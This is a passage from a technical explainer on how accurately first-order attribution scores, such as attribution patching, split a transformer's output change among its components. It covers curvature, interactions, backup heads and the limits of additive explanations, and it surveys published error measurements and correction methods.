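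For example, let the neuron's activation be SiLU(u) × v, where SiLU(u) is u times the sigmoid of u. If u rises from −4 to 4 and v rises from 1 to 2, the activation rises from −0.07 to 7.86. But SiLU slopes slightly downwards at −4, so u gets a score of −0.42, and v gets −0.07 because SiLU(u) is close to zero there. The scores sum to −0.49, but the activation rises by 7.93. Moving u alone raises it by 4.00, and the interaction with v adds another 4.00.

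How we classify the product of u and v depends on how we divide the model into parts. If the whole state that feeds the block is one part, the product adds to that part's own curvature. If earlier heads are separate parts, and one changes u while another changes v, the product is an interaction between those two heads.

#### Backup components

Later components can also change their output when an earlier one is missing. Edin and colleagues list two cases from previous research. Backup attention heads take over when another head is missing. Erasure neurons remove some of what earlier components wrote, so they remove less when one of those components is missing.

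A backup head causes an error in the first-order score only if its response is nonlinear. Suppose that one head writes a = 1 to a logit and a backup head writes 0.5(1 − a). Removing the first head subtracts 1 and makes the backup add 0.5, so the logit falls by 0.5. The gradient includes the backup's response, so the first-order score is also −0.5.

If the backup instead writes ReLU(0.5 − a), it still adds 0.5 when the first head is removed, but its output is zero near a = 1, so it doesn't affect the gradient there. The first head's score is −1, which equals the effect of removing both heads and is twice the effect of removing the first head alone. The score therefore overestimates the effect of removing one part, whereas with redundant positions the scores underestimate a joint effect.

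### Effects that nearly cancel

An erasure neuron can leave a head with a small total effect even if the head writes strongly to the logits. A small error in a first-order estimate of the later layers' response can then cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose a head directly raises a logit by 1.00 and later layers respond by lowering it by 0.90, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the later response by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

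The direct effect passes only through the final normalisation and a matrix multiplication, so its estimate is often fairly accurate. The indirect effect passes through more softmaxes and curved functions. Kramár and colleagues warn that a small relative error in the indirect estimate can by chance make the total estimate orders of magnitude smaller than the true effect.

To see whether this happens in practice, they took the most important feed-forward components that attribution patching had missed and their remedy for cancellation had recovered, and divided each component's direct effect by its total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, while the median over all components with a direct effect was 0.77. If the direct and total effects have the same sign, a ratio of 12.2 means that the indirect effect is −11.2 times the total effect. An error of about 9% in the indirect effect would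 be enough to reduce the estimated total effect to zero. For the ratio of 5.35, it would take an error of about 23%.

The component with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain why it was missed, though two indirect effects might have cancelled. Three components are too few to show how common the problem is.

Cancellation matters much more for ranking components than for dividing up a total. In the example above, the head drops far down the ranking, but its error adds only 0.09 to the residual. A saturated head could add far more.

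### Curvature from the rest of the network

Patching a neuron's input affects the output first through the neuron's own nonlinear function and then through the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang measured the second derivative of the output with respect to a neuron's input and compared it with the second derivative of the neuron's function alone. Across three model families, the first was 2 to 66 times as large as the second, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the first-order estimate with the neuron's own second derivative gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. They conclude that most of the first-order estimate's error comes from the network's response rather than from the nonlinearity at the patched component.

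The comparison supports a narrower conclusion than that. Let the neuron compute f(z) from its input z, and let G be the rest of the network, so that the output is G(f(z)). Its second derivative is

G′ × f″(z) + G″ × f′(z)²,

where G′ and G″ are the first and second derivatives of G with respect to the neuron's activation. The first term is the curvature from the neuron, passed on by the network, and the second is the curvature from the network itself. Zhang and Wang's local measure is f″(z) without the factor G′. That factor differs in size and sign between neurons, so f″(z) could be a poor predictor even if the rest of the network were linear. The low correlation shows that one can't correct a score by looking at the neuron's function alone, but it doesn't show which term is larger.

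Measurements in Pythia-410M suggest that the error of attribution patching depends on where we patch. The median error was 35.2% for neurons patched before their nonlinear activation function and 4.3% for neurons patched after it. The rest of the network is the same in both cases, so the activation function seems to cause much of the error in the first. An attention head's output passes through only a matrix multiplication before it enters the residual stream, so all the curvature in its effect comes from later operations.

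We would therefore expect smoother behaviour closer to the output, where fewer operations remain. Zhang and Wang estimated how quickly the Hessian changes as a head's output moves between its two values. In GPT-2 Small, the median of this estimate fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. Gemma-2-2B didn't show the same steady decline. Its medians stayed between about 0.0001 and 0.0009 throughout the network, with occasional much higher values. Depth is thus a useful guide in one model and a weak one in the other. (The estimates are lower bounds, since they follow only one direction per head.)

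A first-order estimate can miss most of a head's effect. In GPT-2 Small, on prompts like the one about John and Mary, head 11 in layer 4 had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but its first-order estimate was only 0.174, which ranked 27th. Adding the second-order term raised the estimate to 0.404. This recovered 0.23 of the missing 0.59, so more than half of the error came from terms of third or higher order.

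Each of these measurements involves moving one component at a time, so it reflects that component's own curvature, even when the nonlinearity is in a much later layer. Zhang and Wang note that the off-diagonal blocks of the Hessian affect the combined effect of a set of components but not the ranking of components patched separately. They didn't measure these blocks because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components, and GPT-2 Small's 144 heads already form 10,296 pairs.

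### Why transformers can't represent additive models

The softmax also limits which functions a transformer can represent. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, consider models that read a sequence of tokens and choose between two classes. The output F is the logit difference between the classes. An additive model gives every token a fixed weight, which may depend on its position, and computes

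F = b + w₁(t₁) + w₂(t₂) + … + wₙ(tₙ),

where tᵢ is the token at position i and b is a constant.

No transformer covered by the theorem can equal such a model on every sequence from length 1 up to some maximum of at least 2. The theorem assumes that the transformer has no positional embeddings, the vectors that many models add to tokens to mark their positions. It also requires at least one token to have a nonzero weight at the second position or later, which excludes constant functions and functions that depend only on the first token. The result holds for any number of heads and layers, whether each position can attend to the whole text or only to earlier positions.

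The proof uses sequences that repeat one token:

1. Choose a token τ with a nonzero weight at some position j ≥ 2, and compare j − 1 copies of τ with j copies.
2. Without positional embeddings, every copy has the same embedding and therefore the same query, key and value.
3. All the matches are equal, so a position that attends to m copies gives each a weight of 1/m. The average of m identical values is that same value, whatever m is.
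4. The rest of the layer gets the same input at every position and for both lengths, so its outputs are also the same. Repeating the argument for each layer gives the same F for both sequences.
5. The additive model's outputs for the two sequences differ by wⱼ(τ), which isn't zero. This is a contradiction.

The transformer gives "great" and "great great" the same output because attention averages rather than adds. If contributions were additive and "great" added 1.5 to the logit difference, "great great" would add 3.0.

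#### What happens with positional embeddings

Almost all practical language models have some information about position, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Leemann and colleagues argue that these models would still have to undo the softmax for every possible sequence, and that a network of reasonable size can't do this because the number of sequences grows exponentially with length.

This part of the argument is weaker than the proof. Suppose every text begins with a special start token, as inputs to BERT usually do, and a head attends equally to that token and the n words after it. The head can output the sum of the word weights divided by n + 1 in one coordinate and 1/(n + 1) in another. Dividing the first by the second gives the sum of the weights. A feed-forward block can approximate this division over a limited range of lengths without treating each sequence separately.

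Training may not find such a solution. Leemann and colleagues trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, all with positional embeddings, on random texts that averaged 15 words, drawn from a ten-word vocabulary and labelled by a known additive rule. On repetitions of the word "perfect", the models' outputs stayed almost constant as the text got longer, and extra layers didn't help. Simple two-layer ReLU networks learned the rule well. The experiment supports the claim for trained models, although texts with only one repeated word must have been extremely rare in the training data.

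#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a single additive formula that works for all sequences of all lengths. The scores in a first-order split apply only to one pair of inputs, and the theorem does not establish how large the residual is for that pair.

The proof requires texts of different lengths. If every text has exactly n tokens, a head that attends equally to all positions outputs the sum of their values divided by n. With a linear readout, this is an additive model, even without positional embeddings. The contradiction therefore doesn't arise for matched prompts, in which researchers replace some tokens but keep the length the same. Matched prompts can still have large interactions through the mechanisms above.

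The result is more worrying for scores meant to predict the effect of deleting words, because deleting a token shortens the input and redistributes that token's attention weight among the remaining tokens.

#### Two numbers for each token

Leemann and colleagues propose an alternative called SLALOM, short for Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model. It describes each token with a value v and an importance s. The output is

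F = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ,

where αᵢ is exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the importances. The value is the logit difference that the token would produce alone, and the importance determines how much weight it gets when other tokens are present. Adding a constant to every importance changes nothing, so the method fixes their sum over the vocabulary.

Suppose that "good" has value 2 and importance 0, while "terrible" has value −3 and importance 1. When both words appear, they get weights of 0.27 and 0.73, and the output is −1.66, whereas an additive model would give −1. For the text "good good", the output is 2, the same as for "good" alone.

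Unlike an additive model, SLALOM is easy for a transformer to represent, because one attention head whose matches don't depend on the query can compute it. If a model follows SLALOM exactly, its values and importances can be recovered from its outputs. The output for a one-token text is that token's value. In the example, the three outputs 2, −3 and −1.66 give "good" a share of (−1.66 + 3)/(2 + 3) = 0.27 in the pair. The logarithm of 0.27/0.73 is about −1, which is the difference between the two importances. For a vocabulary of size V, this takes 2V − 1 runs. Leemann and colleagues found this procedure numerically unstable, so they fit the values and importances to many outputs instead.

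In tests that deleted up to ten random tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the change in the model's output with a mean squared error up to 70% lower than that of the closest competitor, a method that gives each token one score. SLALOM gives each token two scores, a value and an importance, which carry different information. For film reviews, the average rank correlation with word weights from a simple word-count classifier was 0.64 for the values and 0.34 for the importances.

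We can also linearise SLALOM by shrinking a token's share gradually instead of deleting it. The output's slope with respect to the token's presence is then αᵢ(vᵢ − F). This has the same form as the attention gradient above and is zero for the same reason when every token has the same value. For "good" and "terrible", the slopes are 0.98 and −0.98. The slopes always sum to zero because reducing every token's presence by the same proportion leaves the shares unchanged. First-order deletion scores therefore can't divide SLALOM's output among the tokens, however large that output is.

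Leemann and colleagues instead rank tokens by αᵢvᵢ, which they describe as proportional to the slope. This is true only if the output F is zero. However, the products αᵢvᵢ sum exactly to F, so they divide the output among the tokens when the attention weights are held fixed.

SLALOM covers only one kind of interaction, the competition between tokens for attention. It gives each token a value and an importance that don't depend on the surrounding words, so it can't represent "not good" as the reverse of "good", as a phrase-level explanation could. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases and recommend it only for models with attention-like nonlinearities.

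## Measuring the error of a split

We can't tell from the residual which scores are wrong, or whether the error comes from each part's own curvature or from interactions between parts. To find out, we have to move the parts one at a time and compare each measured effect with its score.

### Separating own curvature from interaction

The comparison uses the identity introduced earlier:

residual = (sum over all parts of single-part effect − score) + (joint effect − sum of single-part effects).

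The first bracket is own curvature and the second is interaction. For a split into n parts, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on both inputs to get F(s) and F(e). If the parts form a complete cut, F(e) − F(s) is their joint effect.
2. Compute the first-order scores with one backward pass from F(s), and subtract their sum from the joint effect. This gives the residual.
3. For each part, run the model with that part alone at its value in e, and subtract F(s) from the output. This gives the single-part effect.
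4. Subtract each part's score from its single-part effect and add up the differences to get the own curvature.
5. Subtract the sum of the single-part effects from the joint effect to get the interaction.

This takes n + 2 evaluations of the output, so splitting a 100-token prompt by position at one layer takes 102. If the parts don't form a complete cut, we need one more run that moves all of them together, because F(e) also reflects changes that bypass the parts. The extra run can also test a supposedly complete cut. If it doesn't reproduce F(e), either the parts leave something out or the patching code has a bug.

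Take the earlier example with two tokens at equal logits, where two parts each add 2 to the target's logit and each score 1. Moving one part alone raises the target's log-probability by 0.566, and moving both raises it by 0.675. Therefore

own curvature = (0.566 − 1) + (0.566 − 1) = −0.868,

interaction = 0.675 − 0.566 − 0.566 = −0.457,

and the residual is −1.325. About two thirds of the error comes from own curvature. The Hessian at the starting point gives −1 for both terms, so it exaggerates the interaction much more than the own curvature.

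If we expand at the other end and move the parts back, each score is −0.036, each single-part effect is −0.109, and the joint effect is −0.675. Own curvature shrinks to −0.146, but the interaction is still −0.457. Swapping the ends never changes the interaction with two parts, but it can with three or more. For the function xyz, the interaction is 1 starting from (0, 0, 0) and 2 starting from (1, 1, 1).

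### Errors that cancel

The scores can be wrong even when the residual is zero. The table compares the two-token example with two invented functions whose inputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

| Output | Scores | Single-part effects | Joint effect | Own curvature | Interaction | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability with two tokens | 1, 1 | 0.566, 0.566 | 0.675 | −0.868 | −0.457 | −1.325 |
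| (x − y)² | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| x + 2x² + 3y − 2y² | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For (x − y)², both scores are 0 and moving both parts together leaves the output unchanged. The split looks perfect only because the parts' combined own curvature of 2 cancels their interaction of −2. Moving either part alone raises the output by 1, which the scores don't reflect.

For x + 2x² + 3y − 2y², even the separate totals for own curvature and interaction are zero. Yet the score for x is 2 too low and the score for y is 2 too high, so the scores rank the two parts in the wrong order. This is visible only in the errors of the individual parts, whose absolute values sum to 4 although the signed errors sum to 0.

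Some cancellation also happens in real models. Zhang and Wang measured it in the second-order own-curvature terms of components whose scores seemed reliable by a test described below. They divided the absolute value of the terms' sum by the sum of their absolute values, so a ratio of 1 means no cancellation. The ratio was 0.641 in Pythia-410M, 0.429 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.197 in Gemma-2-2B. In Gemma, the total was about a fifth of what it would be if all the terms had the same sign.

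Errors that share a sign cause the opposite problem, because they can add up even when each one is negligible. Zhang and colleagues found that many components' errors on a single prompt share a sign. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, an average error of 0.0001 per neuron would add up to 1.4 for one layer at one position.

### Measuring only some of the parts

With thousands of parts, measuring every single-part effect takes too much compute. We can instead measure a random sample and multiply the average error by the number of parts to estimate the own curvature. Subtracting this from the residual gives an estimate of the interaction.

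A few parts can cause most of the error, and a random sample can miss them. In an example from GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that the four worst components accounted for 80% of the total absolute error. If the errors in a split of 144 parts were this concentrated, a random sample of 14 parts would miss all four of the worst parts about two thirds of the time.

Measuring the highest-scoring parts catches some of the large errors, but these parts don't represent the others. Zhang and colleagues used the median error of the highest-scoring neurons to adjust the scores of all the unmeasured neurons, which made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings. It is therefore better to measure the highest-scoring parts completely, measure a random sample of the rest, and extrapolate only from that sample.

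Moving random groups of parts is another useful check. If the scores add up to the actual change when all the parts move, but not when only a random half do, errors are cancelling in the total. In the (x − y)² example, moving x alone reveals the error in one run.

Rounding can also look like error in the split. When a single part has a small effect, that effect is the difference between two nearly equal outputs, and the rounding error at low numerical precision can be larger than the effect. Zhang and colleagues use 32-bit numbers for their reference measurements.

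### How accurate first-order scores have been

Most published tests compare scores with the effects of changing one part at a time. They therefore measure the error from each part's own curvature but not from interactions between parts, so a split can be less accurate than these results suggest.

Syed and colleagues tested edge scores on the small transformer that completes descriptions of Python functions. A straight line fitted to the edges' scores and measured effects accounted for only 27% of the variation (R² = 0.27). Its slope was 0.531, and they concluded from this that the scores make edges look about twice as important as they are.

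The slope of 0.531 doesn't show that the scores overestimate the effects, because wide scatter also flattens a fitted line. In ordinary least squares, the slope for predicting effects from scores times the slope for predicting scores from effects equals R². The second slope would therefore be 0.27/0.531 = 0.51, and by the same reasoning the scores would be half as large as the effects. Together, the two slopes imply that scores and effects vary by about the same amount. There is better evidence of overestimation for a few outlying edges, where Syed and colleagues traced the output along the path and found the concave curve described earlier.

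#### Errors across models and tasks

Zhang and Wang made a much broader comparison, covering fourteen combinations of model and task with models of up to 9 billion parameters. The output was the log-probability of the correct next token. They used three kinds of prompts:

- Name prompts like the one about John and Mary, with the names swapped in the second prompt.
- Year prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year.
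- Factual prompts, which the model should complete with the right fact.

For the year and factual prompts, they made the second prompt by replacing the token at position 3 with a random one.

The main measure is the average absolute error of the scores for the five components with the largest measured effects, divided by the range of measured effects over all components. If the effects range from −0.2 to 0.8, an average error of 0.2 counts as 20%. Because this measure covers only the components with the largest effects, it leaves out any component that has a high score but little effect.

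| Model | Names | Years | Facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 18.1% | 44.1% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | – | 41.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 7.4% (doubtful) | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.8% |

The lowest value, 7.4%, is doubtful. In a footnote, Zhang and Wang call the year task incompatible with Gemma's tokenizer, because the task requires patching a two-digit number as one token and Gemma splits it into several. They leave some results in that row blank for this reason but still report this one. Their description of the setup, with a random token at position 3, wouldn't require a two-digit token, so it is unclear what the row measured. Without it, the errors range from 14.8% to 68.7%.

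The task seems to affect the error more than the size of the model does. The errors are 15% to 22% for names and 42% to 69% for facts, and the error on names is about the same for the 8-billion-parameter Llama as for GPT-2 Small. The higher error on facts may partly reflect the choice of second prompt, since a random word can disturb the model in more ways than a swapped name.

#### Errors for different kinds of parts

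The typical component has a smaller error than the five largest. Zhang and Wang found a median relative error of 4% to 7% across all attention heads in the four models they tested. The median was higher for residual stream states, at 45.4% in Pythia-410M and 42.1% in GPT-2 Small, and for whole feed-forward outputs in Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 45.6%.

This is a problem for splits, because the heads of a single layer don't form a complete cut, while the residual-stream states at all its positions do. The parts with the most accurate scores are therefore not the ones whose scores add up. Nanda had suspected that scores for larger parts would be less accurate because those parts have larger displacements. Kramár and colleagues recommend ordinary activation patching for whole layers when there are few enough of them.

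The choice of output made less difference. When Zhang and Wang scored 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, before the activation function, the error was 33.3% for the raw logit, 38.9% for the logit difference, and 40.9% for both the log-probability and the probability. However, a single neuron barely changes the prediction, so the softmax is nearly linear over that change, which is also why the relative errors for the probability and the log-probability agree. A whole split can change the prediction much more, so the softmax's curvature can cause larger errors.

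#### Sizes and rankings

Scores with large errors can still find many of the right components. Zhang and Wang compared the five highest-scoring heads with the five heads that had the largest measured effects. The average overlap was 78% to 88% on the name prompts, depending on the model, and 31% to 47% on the factual prompts.

Kramár and colleagues tested only how well their method finds the most important components. They say they present no evidence on whether the estimated sizes match the true ones.

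#### Two robot-control models

Accuracy on one model also does not reliably predict accuracy on another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They changed the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and compared first-order scores with activation patching in the layers that generate the movements. They measured effects on the model's training loss for a recorded demonstration, not on a log-probability.

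The correlation between scores and measured effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The changes of direction caused some of the worst errors. At four layers of π0.5, the scores predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, but activation patching gave strongly negative effects, down to about −0.35. Leaving out the changes of direction only raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251.

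A correlation between scores and true effects can't show that their sizes match. If every score were half its correct size, the correlation could still be perfect, but the split would miss half of the change. So the correlation for GR00T N1.7 doesn't show that the scores closely match the sizes of the effects, as Wulff and Cangelosi take it to.

### A score for flagging unreliable estimates

The results so far come from patching every component, which is what a first-order method is supposed to avoid. Zhang and Wang propose a warning that doesn't require patching. For part i, with gradient gᵢ, displacement dᵢ and Hessian block Hᵢᵢ, their reliability score is

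|dᵢᵀ Hᵢᵢ dᵢ| / (2 |gᵢ · dᵢ|).

The numerator and the factor of 2 give the absolute value of the part's second-order term, the leading term of its own curvature. The score divides this by the size of the first-order estimate. Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. When the score is near 1, the second-order term is about as large as the estimate, so including it could roughly double the estimate or cancel it.

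The score requires a nonzero first-order estimate. It also comes with a guarantee if the second-order term isn't zero, the output is twice continuously differentiable near the line between the part's two values, and the Hessian changes along that line at a limited rate L. In that case, the error divided by the first-order estimate is between 1 − α and 1 + α times the reliability score, where

α = L‖dᵢ‖³ / (3 |dᵢᵀ Hᵢᵢ dᵢ|).

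Here, α is the largest possible ratio of the higher-order remainder to the second-order term. If α is 1 or more, the lower limit is zero or negative, and therefore uninformative.

In the two-token example, each part has a first-order estimate of 1 and a second-order term of −0.5, so its reliability score is 0.5. L is at most 0.096, so α is about 0.26 and the relative error should be between 0.37 and 0.63. The measured error is 0.434.

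L is generally unknown for a language model. Zhang and Wang estimated it from three points on each line, then tested whether the higher-order remainder stayed within the resulting limit. It did for 82% of the tested pairs of head and prompt in GPT-2 Small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The remainder can exceed the limit because these estimates of L are only lower bounds.

Even when the reliability score correctly indicates a problem, it can understate the error. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, the underestimated head from the earlier example, has a reliability score of 1.32, but its actual error is 3.4 times its first-order estimate. For the saturated attention weight from earlier, where the gap between matches falls from 8 to −8, the reliability score is 8, but the error is about 185 times the estimate.

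#### How well the warning works

Zhang and Wang tested how well the reliability score detects estimates with a relative error above 50%, using 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad estimate gets a higher reliability score than a randomly chosen good one.

At a threshold of 0.3, the warning flagged 40% of all estimates. It caught 89% of the bad ones, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were bad. Out of 1,000 estimates, it would flag 400, of which about 144 would be bad and 256 good, and it would miss about 18 bad ones. The absence of a warning is therefore more informative than a warning. About 3% of unflagged estimates are bad, compared with 16% of all estimates.

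The share of flagged estimates can vary between experiments on the same model. In another experiment on Pythia-410M with the same threshold, Zhang and Wang flagged only 7.0% of the components.

The warning worked much better when the components were sorted into quarters by the size of their displacement. In all but the smallest quarter, the AUC was above 0.97 in every model evaluated. Sorting by true effect gave the same result. Ratios are unstable when the score and the effect are both near zero, which probably explains the poor results for the smallest quarter. Only displacement is useful for sorting in advance, because finding the true effect requires the patching that the warning is meant to avoid. A component with a tiny displacement may not need a relative warning at all, since its absolute error is often small too.

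#### What it can't detect

The reliability score covers one part at a time and contains no interaction terms. In the earlier example of x + y + xy, it is therefore 0 for both parts, even though the two parts' scores don't add up to the total change. A ReLU that starts with a negative input has zero slope and curvature, so its reliability score is 0/0. Zhang and Wang automatically treat a first-order estimate of zero as unreliable.

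Computing the second-order terms in a batch can also bring interactions in by accident. If we multiply the Hessian by the displacement of all the parts together, the share belonging to part i is

dᵢᵀ Hᵢᵢ dᵢ + (sum over all other parts j of dᵢᵀ Hᵢⱼ dⱼ).

The terms in the bracket are pairwise interactions. Zhang and Wang describe a batched calculation of this kind as a way to save compute. It can estimate the residual of the whole split, but the reliability score as they define it requires displacing one part at a time.

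### Searching for missed effects with random subsets

When we use scores to choose parts for patching, the patching exposes any parts that scored too high. Parts that scored too low never reach that stage. Kramár and colleagues designed a test that puts an upper bound on the effects missed in this way:

1. Set aside the highest-scoring parts for individual patching.
2. Form random subsets of the remaining parts, including each part independently with a fixed probability p.
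3. Move all the parts in a subset to their comparison values together, and measure the joint effect. Repeat this for many subsets.
4. For each part, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it. The difference estimates the part's own effect.
5. Choose a size θ and test, for each part, the hypothesis that its effect is at least θ. If the data reject this for every part, θ is an upper bound on the missed effects.

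A single run provides information about every part, because every part is either in the subset or outside it. For the fifth step, Kramár and colleagues use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the two groups have equal variance. They take the largest p-value over all the parts, so one uncertain part prevents a conclusion. Lowering θ until the test no longer rejects the null hypothesis gives the smallest bound that the data support.

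They set aside the 1,024 highest-scoring parts, then applied the test and calculated bounds at confidence levels of 90%, 99% and 99.9%. In one case, reasonably few samples were enough to bring the bound down to the largest effect the scores had missed. In another, the scores had missed no large effect, and the bound kept falling with more samples. The test takes much less computation when it covers many prompts, because each random subset can use a different prompt.

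#### The assumption of additivity

The test assumes that the effect of moving a subset is approximately the sum of its members' single-part effects. If the effects are exactly additive, the estimate in the fourth step is correct on average. Kramár and colleagues show that under a simple model of interactions, the estimate has a small bias proportional to p. The t-test also relies on additivity, because a sum of many separate effects tends to be normally distributed. They inspected the data and found that the subset effects were usually normally distributed, but suggest resampling the data as a more reliable method that takes more compute.

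Strong redundancy can make the test greatly underestimate effects. Suppose the output rises by 1 if at least one of 21 parts moves, and p is 0.1. Moving any part alone has an effect of 1. But in a random subset, a part makes a difference only if the other 20 are all absent, which happens 12% of the time. The test therefore estimates an effect of 0.12 for each part, and with enough samples it would support a bound far below the true effect of 1.

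A correct bound can also miss the joint effects of parts. If two parts have no effect separately but together lower the output by 1, the test estimates −0.1 for each, again with p = 0.1. A bound of 0.2 on their single-part effects would be correct, but it wouldn't limit their joint effect. A small bound therefore doesn't justify treating all the remaining parts as unimportant. We can check whether they are by moving all of them at once. If the effect is large, we can then use methods that look for the interacting parts.

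### What to report with a split

Readers can judge a split only if they know what it was supposed to add up to and how far off it was. A useful report includes:

- The output, with the target token and any rival token, and the two sets of values, with the one that supplied the gradient.
- The list of parts, and whether moving them all reproduces F(e).
- F(s), F(e), the sum of the scores, and the residual with its sign. These should be in the units of the output, because a residual given as a percentage of the true change becomes meaningless when that change is close to zero.
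- The totals for own curvature and interaction. If there were too many parts to measure, the report should give the number measured and how the researcher chose them.
- The largest errors for individual parts and the sum of the absolute errors, which reveal cancellation.
- For several prompts, the range of residuals as well as their average, since positive and negative residuals cancel in an average.

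A researcher who uses the scores only to choose parts for activation patching can leave out most of this. The important figures are then how many parts they patched, how the measured effects compared with the scores, and what bound they have on the effects of the other parts.

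## Correcting the score of each part

A corrected score can estimate either the effect of moving a part alone or the part's share of the change when all the parts move together. In the two-token example, each part adds 2 to the target token's logit and has a first-order score of 1. Moving one part alone has an effect of 0.566, but an equal share of the joint effect is only 0.338, so a good correction for one quantity can be a poor estimate of the other.

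### Adding the second-order term

The most direct correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion. For a part with displacement d, gradient g and Hessian block H, the corrected score is

g · d + ½ dᵀ H d.

A state with 1,024 numbers has a Hessian block with more than a million entries, but the correction needs only the block's product with d, known as a Hessian-vector product. This takes two backward passes:

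1. Run the model and compute g with a first backward pass. Have the software keep a record of this calculation, so that it can differentiate g as well.
2. Multiply g by d to get a single number, and differentiate that number with respect to the part while holding d fixed. This second backward pass gives Hd.
3. Multiply Hd by d, halve the result and add it to the first-order score.

Zhang and Wang use this term to correct attribution patching. In Pythia-410M, computing the corrected scores took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for the uncorrected ones.

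In the two-token example, the second derivative with respect to the target's logit is −0.25 at the start. Each part's second-order term is therefore ½ × (−0.25) × 2² = −0.5, which lowers its score from 1.0 to 0.5. The true effect of a single part is 0.566, and the remaining 0.066 comes from higher-order terms.

Those terms grow quickly with the displacement. If a part added 8 to the logit instead of 2, its first-order score would be 4 and its second-order term −8. The corrected score would be −4, which is farther from the true effect of 0.693 than the first-order score is. The correction also doesn't help with a ReLU that starts with a negative input, because the slope and the curvature are both zero there.

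### Taking several steps

For large displacements, Zhang and Wang divide the move into K equal steps and apply the second-order formula at the start of each one. Each step is K times shorter, so the bound on its third-order error is K³ times smaller. Adding up K such steps gives a total error of at most

L‖d‖³ / (6K²),

where L again limits how fast the Hessian can change along the line. Doubling the number of steps cuts the bound to a quarter.

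Moving both parts of the two-token example together raises the log-probability by 0.675. The estimated rise is 0 with one step, 0.528 with two and 0.637 with four, so the error falls from 0.675 to 0.147 and then to 0.038.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, needs only first derivatives. It averages the gradients at several points on a path between the two sets of values, then multiplies the average by the displacement. Adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change, so the error approaches zero as the number of points grows.

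The meaning of the scores depends on the path. If each part moves along its own path while all other parts stay fixed at the expansion point, its score approaches the effect of changing that part alone. This removes the error from the part's own curvature but still misses its interactions with other parts. If all the parts move together along one path, each score includes a share of the interactions, so the scores add up to the joint effect.

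| Output | Joint effect | Scores with a path for each part | Scores with one path for all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x + y + xy, from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 3 | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| xy, from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| x + y − xy, from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Log-probability with two tokens | 0.675 | 0.566, 0.566 | 0.338, 0.338 |

The joint path also needs far fewer backward passes. With ten points per path and 1,024 attention heads, it takes 10 per prompt, while a separate path for each head takes 10,240 in total.

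Integrated gradients can be more efficient than second-order steps along the same path. If we divide the path into K equal steps and take the gradient at the midpoint of each, the error again falls as 1/K². The error bound is a quarter of that for K second-order steps, and each step needs one backward pass instead of two. The table compares the methods on the joint move in the two-token example.

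| Method | Backward passes | Estimated rise (true rise 0.675) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient at the start | 1 | 2.000 |
| One second-order step | 2 | 0.000 |
| Gradients at two midpoints | 2 | 0.633 |
| Two second-order steps | 4 | 0.528 |
| Gradients at four midpoints | 4 | 0.665 |

### How well these corrections work in language models

Zhang and Wang tested the second-order correction and integrated gradients with a separate path for each head. The table uses the same error measure as their earlier results, and this measure covers the five components with the largest measured effects.

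| Model and prompts | Uncorrected | One second-order step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2 Small, years | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
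| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |

On name prompts, five steps removed more than 80% of the error in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-410M, one step more than doubled the error, while five steps brought it slightly below its original level. Zhang and Wang attribute the increase to displacements too large for a single second-order expansion.

The large errors that remain on factual prompts are puzzling. Integrated gradients along a head's own path should approach the measured effect, yet ten points left an error of 40.6% in Gemma-2-2B. On the name prompts in Pythia-410M, using 35 points instead of ten increased the error from 17.3% to 18.5%. The remaining error therefore probably has a cause other than too few points, such as a mismatch between the intervention the researchers measured and the one they estimated.

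Zhang and Wang also use the 35-point result to claim that five second-order steps beat integrated gradients with 3.5 times less compute. But integrated gradients with ten points takes the same number of backward passes as five second-order steps, and it was at least as accurate. In a comparison on nine tasks with the same number of backward passes, the two methods were statistically tied on seven, and the second-order steps did better on two.

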